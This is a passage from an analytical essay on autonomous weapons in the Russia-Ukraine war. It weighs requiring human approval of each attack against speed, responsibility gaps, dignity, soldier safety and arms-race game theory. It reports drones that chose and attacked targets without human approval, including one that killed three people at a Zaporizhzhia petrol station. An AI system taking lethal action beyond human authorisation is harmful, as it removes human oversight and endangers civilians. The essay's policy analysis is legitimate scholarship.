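The software has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of its total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by the CSIS study's author that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones received AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. Longer-range drones followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys that spring, despite jamming.

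Nearly all of this is steering. Russia's Tyuvik drones also home in on targets by themselves only after operators have chosen them, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In June 2026, pilots still flew most drones on the front, and Ukraine's principle was to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions (AsiaOne, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026). In September, fully autonomous drones still did not dominate the battlefield, according to McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

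Targeting software is still worse than people at finding targets. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an officer in Ukraine's drone forces saying that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, said that its model identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty and that the next version would equal the best pilots. The founder has a product to sell, and the certainty figure is the model's own estimate, which may differ from how often it is right.

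If the officer is correct, a drone that chooses its own targets would currently do worse than one with a working link to a good pilot. It would do better only where there is no link, because the alternative is no attack.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) describes a 2024 test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the decision to attack. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is true, armies have been able to do this since 2024, but we still wouldn't know whether the drones hit more of the right targets than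 pilots would have.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) says that analysis of the debris showed the drone had selected its target by itself. According to an Asia Times article citing the *New York Times*, someone had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and on the approach its software chose exactly what to hit, probably the propane tanks. Whether a human or the machine chose the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or a tank. If it was the station, the attack may even have complied with a rule requiring human approval.

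Specialists have the same trouble with whole classes of weapon. CSIS's 2026 essay says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but it later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Until armies publish which decisions these drones make without a human, any figure for the benefit of removing the human is mostly a guess.

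### What each restriction costs

Besides requiring human approval, a rule could limit any of the seven dimensions of a weapon's freedom. How much speed and effectiveness the weapon would lose depends on the mission. The table gives rough judgments for three cases: a ship defending itself against many missiles at once, drones hunting vehicles under jamming, and a planned strike on a fixed site such as a refinery.

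| Restriction | Ship against a salvo | Vehicle hunt under jamming | Planned strike on a fixed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | High | Low if the link fails late, high if it fails early | Very low |
| Narrow target profile | Low | Medium | None |
| Small area | Low | High, unless someone has just seen the target | None |
| Short duration | Medium | High | Low |
| Few attacks | High | Medium | Low |
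| No civilians nearby | Low | High | High in a city |
| No replanning | Low | Medium | Low |
| Working recall | Low | High | Medium |

Limiting the target profile and area does little to weaken the ship's defences, because the missiles come to the ship and hardly anything civilian approaches at 850 metres per second. Limiting the number of attacks is dangerous, because if twelve missiles arrive and the system may engage only eight, four get through. The defences can also have a working off switch with little loss of effectiveness, since the control panel is on board.

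Human approval slows the refinery strike much less than it slows a missile defence. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that can hit targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, told CSIS that before a mission he usually receives a 15- to 20-page analysis of the target, with a minute-by-minute plan. If planners spend two days on such a document, a five-minute approval adds less than 0.2 per cent to the time. Because a refinery does not move, planners can also fix the target, area and route beforehand without making the strike less effective. Only the ban on endangering civilians is likely to rule out a strike that the army wants to make.

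The vehicle hunt is the hardest case. If there is one suitable vehicle per 20 square kilometres, scattered at random, a drone that searches 40 square kilometres has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. If a rule restricts it to 4 square kilometres, the chance drops to 18 per cent. Shortening the flight also lowers the chance, because the drone covers less ground. But if a scout saw the vehicle two minutes ago, a small search area is enough and the restriction makes little difference.

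A narrow target profile can fail if the enemy changes what its equipment looks like. After Operation Spiderweb, the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, apparently to thwart drones that identify targets by comparing them with stored images. A broader profile would be harder to evade this way, but it would also match more unintended targets.

A rule that operators must be able to recall a drone would affect Ukraine's self-steering drones more than a rule that they must approve the strike. Operators often lose the link in the last few seconds of flight, so a strict recall rule would remove much of the advantage of a drone that can steer itself to the target.

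### Is speed worth having?

Attackers can often choose when to strike, so a faster attack isn't always better, though much of the argument for removing the approver assumes it is. An army that plans to destroy a bridge can start the approval an hour earlier and strike at the same minute. Starting early works for targets that stay put and for attacks that commanders expect to make. It doesn't help a crew that comes across a missile launcher about to fire, or tank crews that spot each other at the same moment.

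Firing faster also doesn't always help to win faster. In the 2003 strike aimed at Saddam Hussein, about an hour passed between the first report and the explosion. A two-minute approval would have taken about 3 per cent of that time, and skipping it would have made no difference because the information about his location was wrong. A shortage of weapons can also matter more than a shortage of time. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. If each took five minutes to check, the work would occupy 25 people on 40-hour weeks. But if the army had weapons for only 3,000 of those targets, removing the checks would not increase the number destroyed.

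The objection that human approval adds little time is strong today but will weaken as armies automate the rest of an attack. If the other steps take 60 minutes, a one-minute approval is less than 2 per cent of the total. If software cuts those steps to 2 minutes, the same approval is a third. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI systems could eventually outrun humans, who would then slow decisions down. His forecast depends partly on whether the enemy is also faster, a question for the discussion of competition between states. Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

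Defenders of human control also answer that a person can approve a bounded mission in advance. The Congressional Research Service explains that American policy already works this way, by tying each weapon to the time and area its commander intended. The captain who switches on the ship's gun for ten minutes has used human judgment without delaying any shot.

That is a good reason to think a human can stay involved at high speed, but accepting it means dropping the claim that a human must approve every attack. Early approval satisfies the strict rule only if the human can identify the actual targets beforehand, as with the refinery or the slow drones nine minutes away.

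Bounding the mission restricts the weapon to a small area and a short time. The ship can easily accept those limits, but for drones hunting vehicles they are among the most burdensome restrictions in the table. An army that wants to search widely under jamming can't avoid them by approving the mission in advance.

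## Responsibility, dignity and the saving of lives

So far, the case for human approval has depended on how many wrong attacks it prevents and how much it delays the right ones. Several philosophers think it would be wrong to let a machine kill without a human decision even if the machine never made a mistake. Others think armies can justifiably use autonomous weapons, and perhaps should, if the weapons would wrongly kill fewer people than humans would.

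The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) repeats the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Better engineering could stop a weapon from confusing a bus with a troop carrier, but it could not answer an objection to delegating the decision at all. Objections also differ in whether they get stronger as a weapon gains freedom. One that applies equally to the ship's gun and to a swarm hunting vehicles would require human approval for both, while one that depends on the weapon's freedom might require it only for the swarm.

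### Who answers for a wrongful death

A *responsibility gap* is a wrongful harm for which no human deserves the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) identified this problem in machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

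A machine that learns can end up outside the control of both its manufacturer and its operator. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the flow of passengers, and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have designed out such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error.

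Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a military case. An aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and surrendered. It has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here nobody could justly stand trial:

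1. An army may use a weapon only if someone is justly responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. If the weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The officer who sent it is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. So an army may not use a weapon that is autonomous enough.

Sparrow bases the demand for a responsible person on respect for the enemy. He thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, and directs his demand at weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. He believes that anti-personnel mines already fail to meet this demand.

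Programmers are to blame for a weapon's mistakes if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers of a weapon that learns from experience would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Blaming the weapon makes no sense unless someone could punish it. Sparrow considers docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it, but none of these would be a punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that made us sympathize with it. A machine like that would be a moral person, so if it died in a soldier's place, a person would still have died.

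Only the premise about the officer is seriously disputed. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow agrees that it is fair to hold them responsible for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 in the same way. He thinks this stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be held responsible for them.

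*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, even someone who nearly is. A person who lets a learner drive alone is still to blame even if the learner had almost passed the driving test.

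This seems right about Kony, but Kony wanted unjust killings. Command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for crimes they ordered or should have prevented, also covers less wicked officers. An officer who sends a drone over a town without finding out whether it can recognise surrender is reckless, and the wrong lies in the decision to launch. But if the officer read the test results, kept the drone to a suitable area and had no reason to expect what it did, there seems to be nothing to blame the officer for. Command responsibility closes most of the responsibility gap, as long as courts look at the decision to launch and don't let commanders escape blame by blaming the machine. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, fears that commanders will try to do this.

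### Tolerated risk

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would deserve blame for some of the remaining deaths, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong. They compare it to a bridge built for vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a 7-ton lorry brings the bridge down, the driver is to blame. If it falls because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to strengthen it could have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term *tolerance level* for how reliable a system morally must be.

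For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the failure rate is acceptable. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. The company that sells the drug is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not blameworthy if the drug stays within the limit. On this view, an army might permissibly use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller set two conditions for this. Enemy civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

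Drivers choose to use a bridge and benefit from it, whereas civilians don't choose to have armed machines overhead. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of a dam. Villagers in a valley that often floods face a new danger if the council builds a dam, because it could burst, but they are still better off if their total risk of drowning falls. Civilians in a war already face a risk from human soldiers, and a machine that lowered it would benefit them too.

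Lowering total risk is not enough if the risk is distributed unfairly. Simpson and Müller describe a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. Halving everyone's risk would leave 20 deaths. Another policy would reduce the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 deaths. The unequal policy saves more lives, but Simpson and Müller object to it because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the others.

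Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons can avoid this objection because they would lower the risk to civilians. But the risk could fall on average and still rise for some. One of their examples is a machine that hunts the armed pick-up trucks of Islamic State. Suppose human soldiers would kill 1 in 1,000 of a region's 100,000 civilians, or 100 people. The machines cut the risk to 1 in 2,000 for the 90,000 civilians who never travel in pick-ups, but raise it to 1 in 250 for the 10,000 who do. They kill 45 people in the larger group and 40 in the smaller. Total deaths fall from 100 to 85, but civilians who travel in pick-ups face four times the risk. This looks impermissible by Simpson and Müller's own principle, so an army would have to show that the risk falls for civilians who resemble targets, and not only for civilians in general.

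The condition that the risk must be as low as possible also affects when an army should require human approval. If a reviewer would stop 20 of 100 wrong attacks, and there is time for review and a working communications link, an army that leaves out the reviewer has neglected a precaution. Leaving out the reviewer is not neglect when a crew has only a few seconds to fire at an incoming missile.

Sparrow's argument becomes stronger as a weapon gains freedom, because the commander can foresee less of what it will do. A commander who sends out a swarm for two days and lets it change its own methods can foresee far less than the captain with the ship's gun. Learning makes a weapon's behaviour even harder to foresee. The German research institute GIGA (2026) distinguishes systems that finish learning before deployment from those that keep learning in the field, whose behaviour may drift from what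 lawyers reviewed.

A more accurate machine would leave fewer responsibility gaps, but it wouldn't eliminate them. Matthias points out that a good average doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular failure, but the number of failures matters too. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people and every killer would stand trial, while machines would wrongly kill 10 people and nobody would be tried. It would be hard to justify the 90 additional deaths by saying that someone was tried for them. Trials may also deter later crimes, but then the comparison should include those crimes too.

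### Someone to blame

Sparrow grants that human approval of every attack would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, so his argument appears to support mandatory approval. Each strike could then be traced to a person, but that person might not deserve the blame. The supervisor with twelve seconds for each strike would make an ideal scapegoat because she pressed the button, even though other people set the time limit.

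Sparrow worries about this kind of injustice to officers and recognises that human approval doesn't remove it. If a fighter pilot's computer wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for firing. Asaro, who wants a human decision in every use of force, is also wary of token approval. He writes that a poorly trained person who must approve targets rapidly "may be no better than an automaton", and considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position.

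The strike on the school at Minab shows how blame can be misplaced. If a human approved it, that person probably relied on a record that others had failed to update. Punishing only the approver would excuse whoever neglected the record and whoever cut the staff.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who signed such a promise would have a strong motive to insist on thorough tests, and the victims' families would know whom to pursue. But a promise to take the blame doesn't make anyone guilty, just as an innocent volunteer doesn't become a murderer by offering to serve a murderer's sentence. (Bills that would name an accountable commander come up in the comparison of rules.)

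We can therefore fairly blame the person who approved an attack only if they had the information, time, authority and working veto that control requires. If they did not, requiring human approval means that the wrong person goes to prison for a death that would otherwise have been nobody's fault.

### Death by calculation

Suppose that someone could always fairly take the blame. Some critics would still object to the way the victim died. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on these weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Machines, he said, "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have life-and-death powers over humans (JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013)). Put together, his argument and Asaro's run roughly as follows:

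1. Every person has a dignity that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. Respecting it requires a human who understands the value of a life to consider whether to take this one.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills, no human has considered that life.
4. So it is wrong to kill a person with an autonomous weapon, even if the target is lawful and the weapon makes no mistake.

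Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, finds that writers use "dignity" to mean, among other things, a worth that nobody can lose, social standing, and admirable conduct. People say both that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity and that every prisoner had a dignity nobody could take away. In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop complains that opponents of the weapons seldom explain which meaning they intend. If dignity means the capacity to make one's own choices, any weapon that harms people violates it. If it means a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be degrading, but Pop notes that the critics do not argue this.

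The critics give reasons for requiring a human to consider each death. According to Sharkey, Heyns argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heyns (2017) adds that the people in whose name the machine kills also lose something, because they no longer make a moral decision. Asaro compares killing to a trial. Due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits one's case, and he thinks only human reason can answer that question. But the comparison works better for police than for armies, because a soldier in battle has no right to a hearing and the enemy may lawfully shoot him without considering his circumstances.

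Artillery is a more serious difficulty for the argument. A gun crew fires at a map reference several kilometres away, and the shell kills whoever is there. Nobody has considered any of those lives individually. If this violates dignity, so does much of modern war, and requiring approval for autonomous weapons would remove only a small part of the wrong. A defender could say someone considered the bombardment as a whole and accepted the deaths it would cause, but so has a commander who sends a drone into four square kilometres of desert for fifteen minutes.

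Mines don't deliberate either, but they are a weaker counterexample, because many people think anti-personnel mines are wrong and a 1997 treaty bans them. The ban does not prove that dignity was the reason, since Rosert and Sauer note in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the campaign against mines drew on the principle of distinction, which mines violate by killing soldiers and civilians alike.

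In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings, but still thinks the weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. A reply to him, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, critics have struggled to agree on a property that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always an offence against dignity.

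One possible difference between autonomous weapons and artillery is that some autonomous weapons classify people. A sentry gun set to fire at people kills someone solely because they match its target profile, which seems different from killing whoever happens to stand where a shell lands. But not all autonomous weapons classify people. The Harpy, which hunts radar, classifies radio signals, and the people beside the transmitter die much as they would under artillery fire.

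Simpson and Müller expect the horror of robot killing to fade, as the initial reluctance to use self-checkout machines did. They add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that soldiers no longer find artillery insulting. But getting used to something doesn't make it right. Sharkey mentions that earlier societies didn't regard slavery as an affront to dignity.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that this is not the most compelling objection. She finds it more convincing that machines can't tell civilians from combatants reliably or understand a human situation. Her judgment about dignity seems correct, but better software might defeat her preferred objection. Rosert and Sauer would put dignity first because, if a campaign calls the weapons unlawful for being indiscriminate, they become acceptable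 once they can tell civilians from combatants. No software could defeat the dignity argument, but it is less precise because the meaning of dignity is disputed.

As Asaro states it, the dignity argument applies equally to every autonomous weapon that might kill someone, however little freedom the weapon has. The version about sorting people depends on only one dimension of that freedom, the target profile. This version is a reason to forbid a gun that searches a village street for people to shoot, even for ten minutes, but it hardly applies to a ship's gun that fires at missiles.

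Both versions would still hold if a machine made fewer errors than people. Asaro says that no level of performance could make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a human in such decisions. This is a strength if one shares his premise, but it can mean accepting more deaths. Suppose that a campaign in which humans approve the attacks would wrongly kill 20 civilians, and the same campaign without human approval would wrongly kill 10. Under Asaro's principle, the army should choose the campaign that kills 20, even though the ten additional victims also had dignity. The principle also requires the approval to be an informed and considered decision about the life in question, and humans in war often kill without making one.

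### Acting for the right reasons

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises a related objection that the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made in 2015. They held that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to a set of rules, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. These are separate claims, and the first is about what machines can do.

The argument that machines can't make moral judgments because no rules capture them applies to machines whose programmers must write down every rule. It is weaker against neural networks, which, as Matthias observed in 2004, can learn to make distinctions that their own trainers can't spell out. Whether a network could learn moral distinctions this way needs testing. If one did, nobody could read what it had learned, so its behaviour would be harder to foresee and the officer harder to blame for it.

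The claim about reasons does not depend on ability:

1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to have a person killed by an agent that does not act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to have a person killed by a machine.

A hypothetical case tests the premise about agents. A soldier hates the enemy's ethnic group and joined the army to kill its members. In battle he shoots an enemy machine-gunner who is firing at his platoon. The shot is lawful, and a comrade with better motives would have taken it too. The soldier is a worse person than his comrade, but it is hard to see how he has wronged the gunner more than the comrade would have.

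Most people would still not want the army to recruit him. The main reason is surely that his hatred will affect what he does on another day, when a wounded enemy tries to surrender. If the army somehow knew he would never break a rule, much of the objection would disappear, although something ugly may remain in using a man's hatred as a weapon. There is even less reason to object to the machine, because it has no motive at all, hateful or otherwise.

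The machine also may not be the agent whose reasons count. A bullet has no reasons either, and nobody objects, because the reasons belong to the person who fires it. If an autonomous weapon is a tool, we should examine the commander's reasons instead. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the objection that the machine has no reasons and Sparrow's argument, and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

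The more freedom a weapon has, the less the commander's reasons cover what it does. If a drone may attack only one type of radar in one stretch of desert, the commander has a reason for every strike it could make. If software may choose its own intermediate goals, it might destroy a bridge that no human had thought of destroying, and nobody would have had a reason for killing the people on it. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons with wide freedom to replan. Greater accuracy would not answer it, because it concerns motives rather than mistakes. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claimed only that the weapons are wrong other things being equal, so saving enough lives could outweigh their objection.

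### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin sees a machine's lack of feeling as an advantage. His case for autonomous weapons can be set out like this:

1. Armies should fight in the way that breaks the law of war least often.
2. Soldiers sometimes break it because they are frightened, angry or trying to stay alive.
3. Engineers can build weapons that have none of these motives and that keep within the law.
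4. Such weapons would break the law less often than soldiers do.
5. So armies should use them.

Asaro describes Arkin's proposed "ethical governor". Programmers would translate the law and the commander's orders into constraints, and the governor would block any action that violated them. The machine could also take risks that nobody would ask of a person. A soldier who sees a figure with a long object in a doorway may shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait to see whether the object is a rifle or a broom, because the army loses only equipment if the robot is shot.

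Autonomous weapons could reduce the crimes that soldiers commit out of fear or anger. But Sharkey reports the worry that removing humans would also remove compassion, which sometimes saves civilians. Soldiers have also refused orders to massacre people, whereas a machine would obey whoever set its constraints. Autonomous weapons could therefore make it easier for a government to commit crimes as a matter of policy, and whether this outweighs the benefit depends on the government.

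Critics have mostly attacked the claim that engineers can make the weapons obey the law. Asaro uses the example of civilians, who lose their protection from attack if they join the fighting. Under ICRC guidelines, an act counts as joining the fighting only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Applying these tests takes an understanding of tactics, causes and intentions. Sharkey, comparing people with the machines of 2018, adds that a person can recognise insurgents burying their dead, or children forced to carry rifles. GIGA found in 2026 that autonomous weapons still could not reliably tell fighters from civilians in cities, and that AI could not yet fully replicate a trained soldier's judgment, but added that this may soon change. However, a weapon that attacks only submarines does not have to make these distinctions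 between people.

A weakness in the argument, at least as a case against approval, is its choice of comparison. Arkin compares machines with soldiers under fire, but an officer who approves drone strikes from a bunker far away is not afraid of dying either. The same robot could wait in front of the same doorway and send the officer a picture. Most of the benefit comes from taking the frightened soldier out of the street, and an approval rule allows that. (Distance has its own dangers. GIGA warns that remote operators may become desensitised to violence.)

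Comparing the same weapon with and without a human approver, on the same kind of mission, would settle whether it does better alone. Suppose that 1 per cent of approved attacks are unlawful. Even if an army carried out 300 unapproved attacks without a single unlawful one, that would not show that the weapon was better alone, because its true rate could still be almost 1 per cent. If the true rate without approval were half as high, testers would need about 4,700 attacks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Armies would have to get most of these from trials with realistic decoys and actors, and then check the results against investigations of real strikes.

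The investigators would have to judge whether each attack was lawful, not only whether the weapon hit what it aimed at. They would also have to record the number of attacks along with the error rates. If removing the approver halves the rate of unlawful attacks but lets the army attack three times as often, the number of unlawful attacks rises by half. Because of the pick-up trucks, they would need separate figures for civilians who look like fighters.

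No published comparison comes close to this, so for now the humanitarian argument is a reason to run trials. It gets weaker as a weapon gains freedom, because good results in a small area with a narrow target profile are weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a large area with a broad one. If trials found a machine that errs less than people, as the argument needs, anyone relying on the arguments from dignity and right reasons would have to justify the extra deaths caused by requiring human approval.

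### Needless risk to soldiers

Arkin's argument concerns the victims of unlawful attacks. Strawser, who helped to develop the right-reasons objection, had earlier argued from the safety of the attackers. In a 2010 article that Simpson and Müller cite, he defended a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. Applied to autonomous weapons, his reasoning would be:

1. A commander with a just aim must not expose soldiers to lethal risk without need.
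2. An autonomous weapon could achieve some of these aims as well as soldiers could, with no soldier in danger.
3. So in those cases the commander must use the autonomous weapon.

The duty to avoid needless risk is hard to deny. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person can, it would be wrong to send the person. The legal scholar Paul Kahn objects that combatants may injure each other only while both sides are at risk, but that rule would forbid a sniper from firing from a safe position. Simpson and Müller think that Strawser and others have answered the objection convincingly.

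The doubtful premise is that the weapon must be *autonomous* to keep soldiers safe. Strawser was writing about aircraft with remote pilots, who are already out of danger. Letting the aircraft attack without approval would not make them any safer. Autonomy does protect people in a few situations, such as when a drone crew must stay close to the front to keep its radio link, or when a ship's crew faces a fast missile. In the earlier missile example, waiting for approval raised the chance that the missile got through from 9 to 30 per cent. With 200 sailors on board, that is a great deal of risk to impose for an approval that would almost always be given.

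Another objection is that removing the human approver may shift risk from soldiers to civilians. If it would save one soldier but kill five more civilians, the danger to the soldier was not needless. Simpson and Müller reject the view that soldiers may reduce their own risk by increasing that of enemy civilians, though some military ethicists defend it. If Simpson and Müller are right, an army may count its soldiers' safety in favour of an autonomous weapon only after showing that civilians are no worse off.

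Giving a weapon more freedom does not strengthen this argument, because a soldier is equally safe whether the weapon searches four square kilometres or four hundred. The risk to civilians grows with the area if it contains things the weapon could mistake for targets, so the argument works best for weapons with little freedom, especially defences at sea. A machine that made fewer mistakes than people would remove the objection about civilians. A commander would still have no reason to do without a human approver who is already out of danger, unless approval took too long or the approver made the results worse.

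## Competition between states and accidental escalation

A government may accept that human approvers save lives and still refuse to require them, because it fears losing a war to an enemy that doesn't. Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, gave a current version of this argument in late May 2026 in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needs to be able to remove the human when required, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He added that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and would stick to them. (By November he had left the post, and PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026) called him a former defence minister.)

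Spelled out in full, the competitive argument goes further than Carns did:

1. Rival states will let their weapons attack without human approval.
2. A force that does this has a decisive advantage over one that waits for approval.
3. So a state that insists on approval will lose to a rival that doesn't.
4. No state should accept a rule that would make it lose.
5. So no state should insist on approval.

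The premise that rivals will remove human control is partly a guess about their intentions. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* asserts that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing humans. Officially, China says all relevant weapons must be under human control, and Russia calls human control an important constraint. Such statements are easy to make, and the Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to let some Lancet drones strike autonomously, though how far humans are involved is unclear. But the best-known report of drones killing soldiers without human approval concerns Ukraine, which Britain supports, so a state need not be an unscrupulous adversary to remove human control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, cites the same attack as a reason to negotiate a treaty.

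Nobody knows whether removing the human gives a decisive advantage. It helps a great deal against fast missiles and where jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon early, and much less elsewhere. People also defend the claim of a decisive advantage with evidence that armed forces need AI, which is a different claim. For example, Koopman (2026), in *UK defence chief*, reports a warning from Britain's most senior officer that the country risks losing wars unless it adopts AI much faster. But an army can use AI to steer drones, sort intelligence and plan supplies while a human still approves every attack.

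### A game with two states

Even if both premises are true of some rivals, the conclusion depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. In a simple model, two states each decide whether to keep or remove human approval. If both keep it, each scores 0. A state that removes it loses 2 points through its own accidents, such as shooting down friendly aircraft. If only one state removes it, that state also gains a military advantage, and its rival suffers a loss. If both remove it, their advantages cancel out, but each loses 1 more point because their systems may provoke each other.

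The table shows one state's score for three invented sets of values. In the "arms race" column, the advantage adds 5 to the score of the state that has it and subtracts 5 from the other state's score. In the "mutual fear" column, it adds only 1 but still subtracts 5. In the last column, both figures are 1.

| This state | Its rival | Arms race | Mutual fear | Small advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
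| Keeps approval | Keeps approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes it | Keeps approval | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Keeps approval | Removes it | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Removes it | Removes it | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The competitive argument is right about the arms race. A state does better by removing approval whether its rival keeps it (3 rather than 0) or removes it (−3 rather than −5). Both states therefore remove it and score −3, although both would have scored 0 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When the advantage is small, the argument is wrong. A state should then keep approval even if it knows that its rival won't, because −1 is better than −3.

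Mutual fear may be the most realistic case for a government that doesn't want to conquer anyone. It would gain little from having the better force but could lose its independence by having the worse one, so it should do whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will remove approval with probability *p*, keeping approval scores −5*p* on average and removing it scores −1 − 2*p*, so keeping it is better as long as *p* is below one third. Ministers who repeatedly say that the enemy has no scruples can raise their own government's estimate of *p* above one third. If the enemy's ministers do the same, both governments can end up removing approval out of fear.

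An agreement could work even in the arms race if each side would probably catch the other cheating. Suppose both promise to keep human approval, and each will drop it if it discovers that the other has. A side that cheats scores 3 if its rival doesn't notice in time to respond and −3 if it does. If the probability of being caught in time is *q*, cheating scores 3 − 6*q* on average, which is worse than the 0 from keeping the promise when *q* is above one half. So restraint fails when the advantage is large and cheating is hard to see. It also fails if one surprise attack could win the war, because the victim would discover the cheating too late.

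Carns's wish for the *ability* to remove the human fits this game better than the full competitive argument does. If a state could switch off human approval within a day, its rival would gain little by cheating first. But the switch would also make it very hard for others to know whether the state still requires approval.

### Checking a software setting

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a drone needs human approval to fire. The Super aEgis II sentry gun looks the same whether or not it needs an operator's password. An army could show inspectors a thousand drones that need approval, then remove that requirement from all of them with a software update the following night. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes plans for a tank designed to kill "at the flip of a switch". It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears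 that governments will drop requirements for human control as soon as it is politically convenient.

An honest army might also change a drone's autonomy setting constantly. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* points out that an attack drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory in one flight, so the appropriate setting can change "block by block and hour by hour". If a treaty allowed these changes, inspecting the drone at its base would show almost nothing about the settings used in flight.

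Observers also can't tell by watching the drones in combat whether an operator approved the target beforehand, because a drone that has lost its link attacks the same way in both cases.

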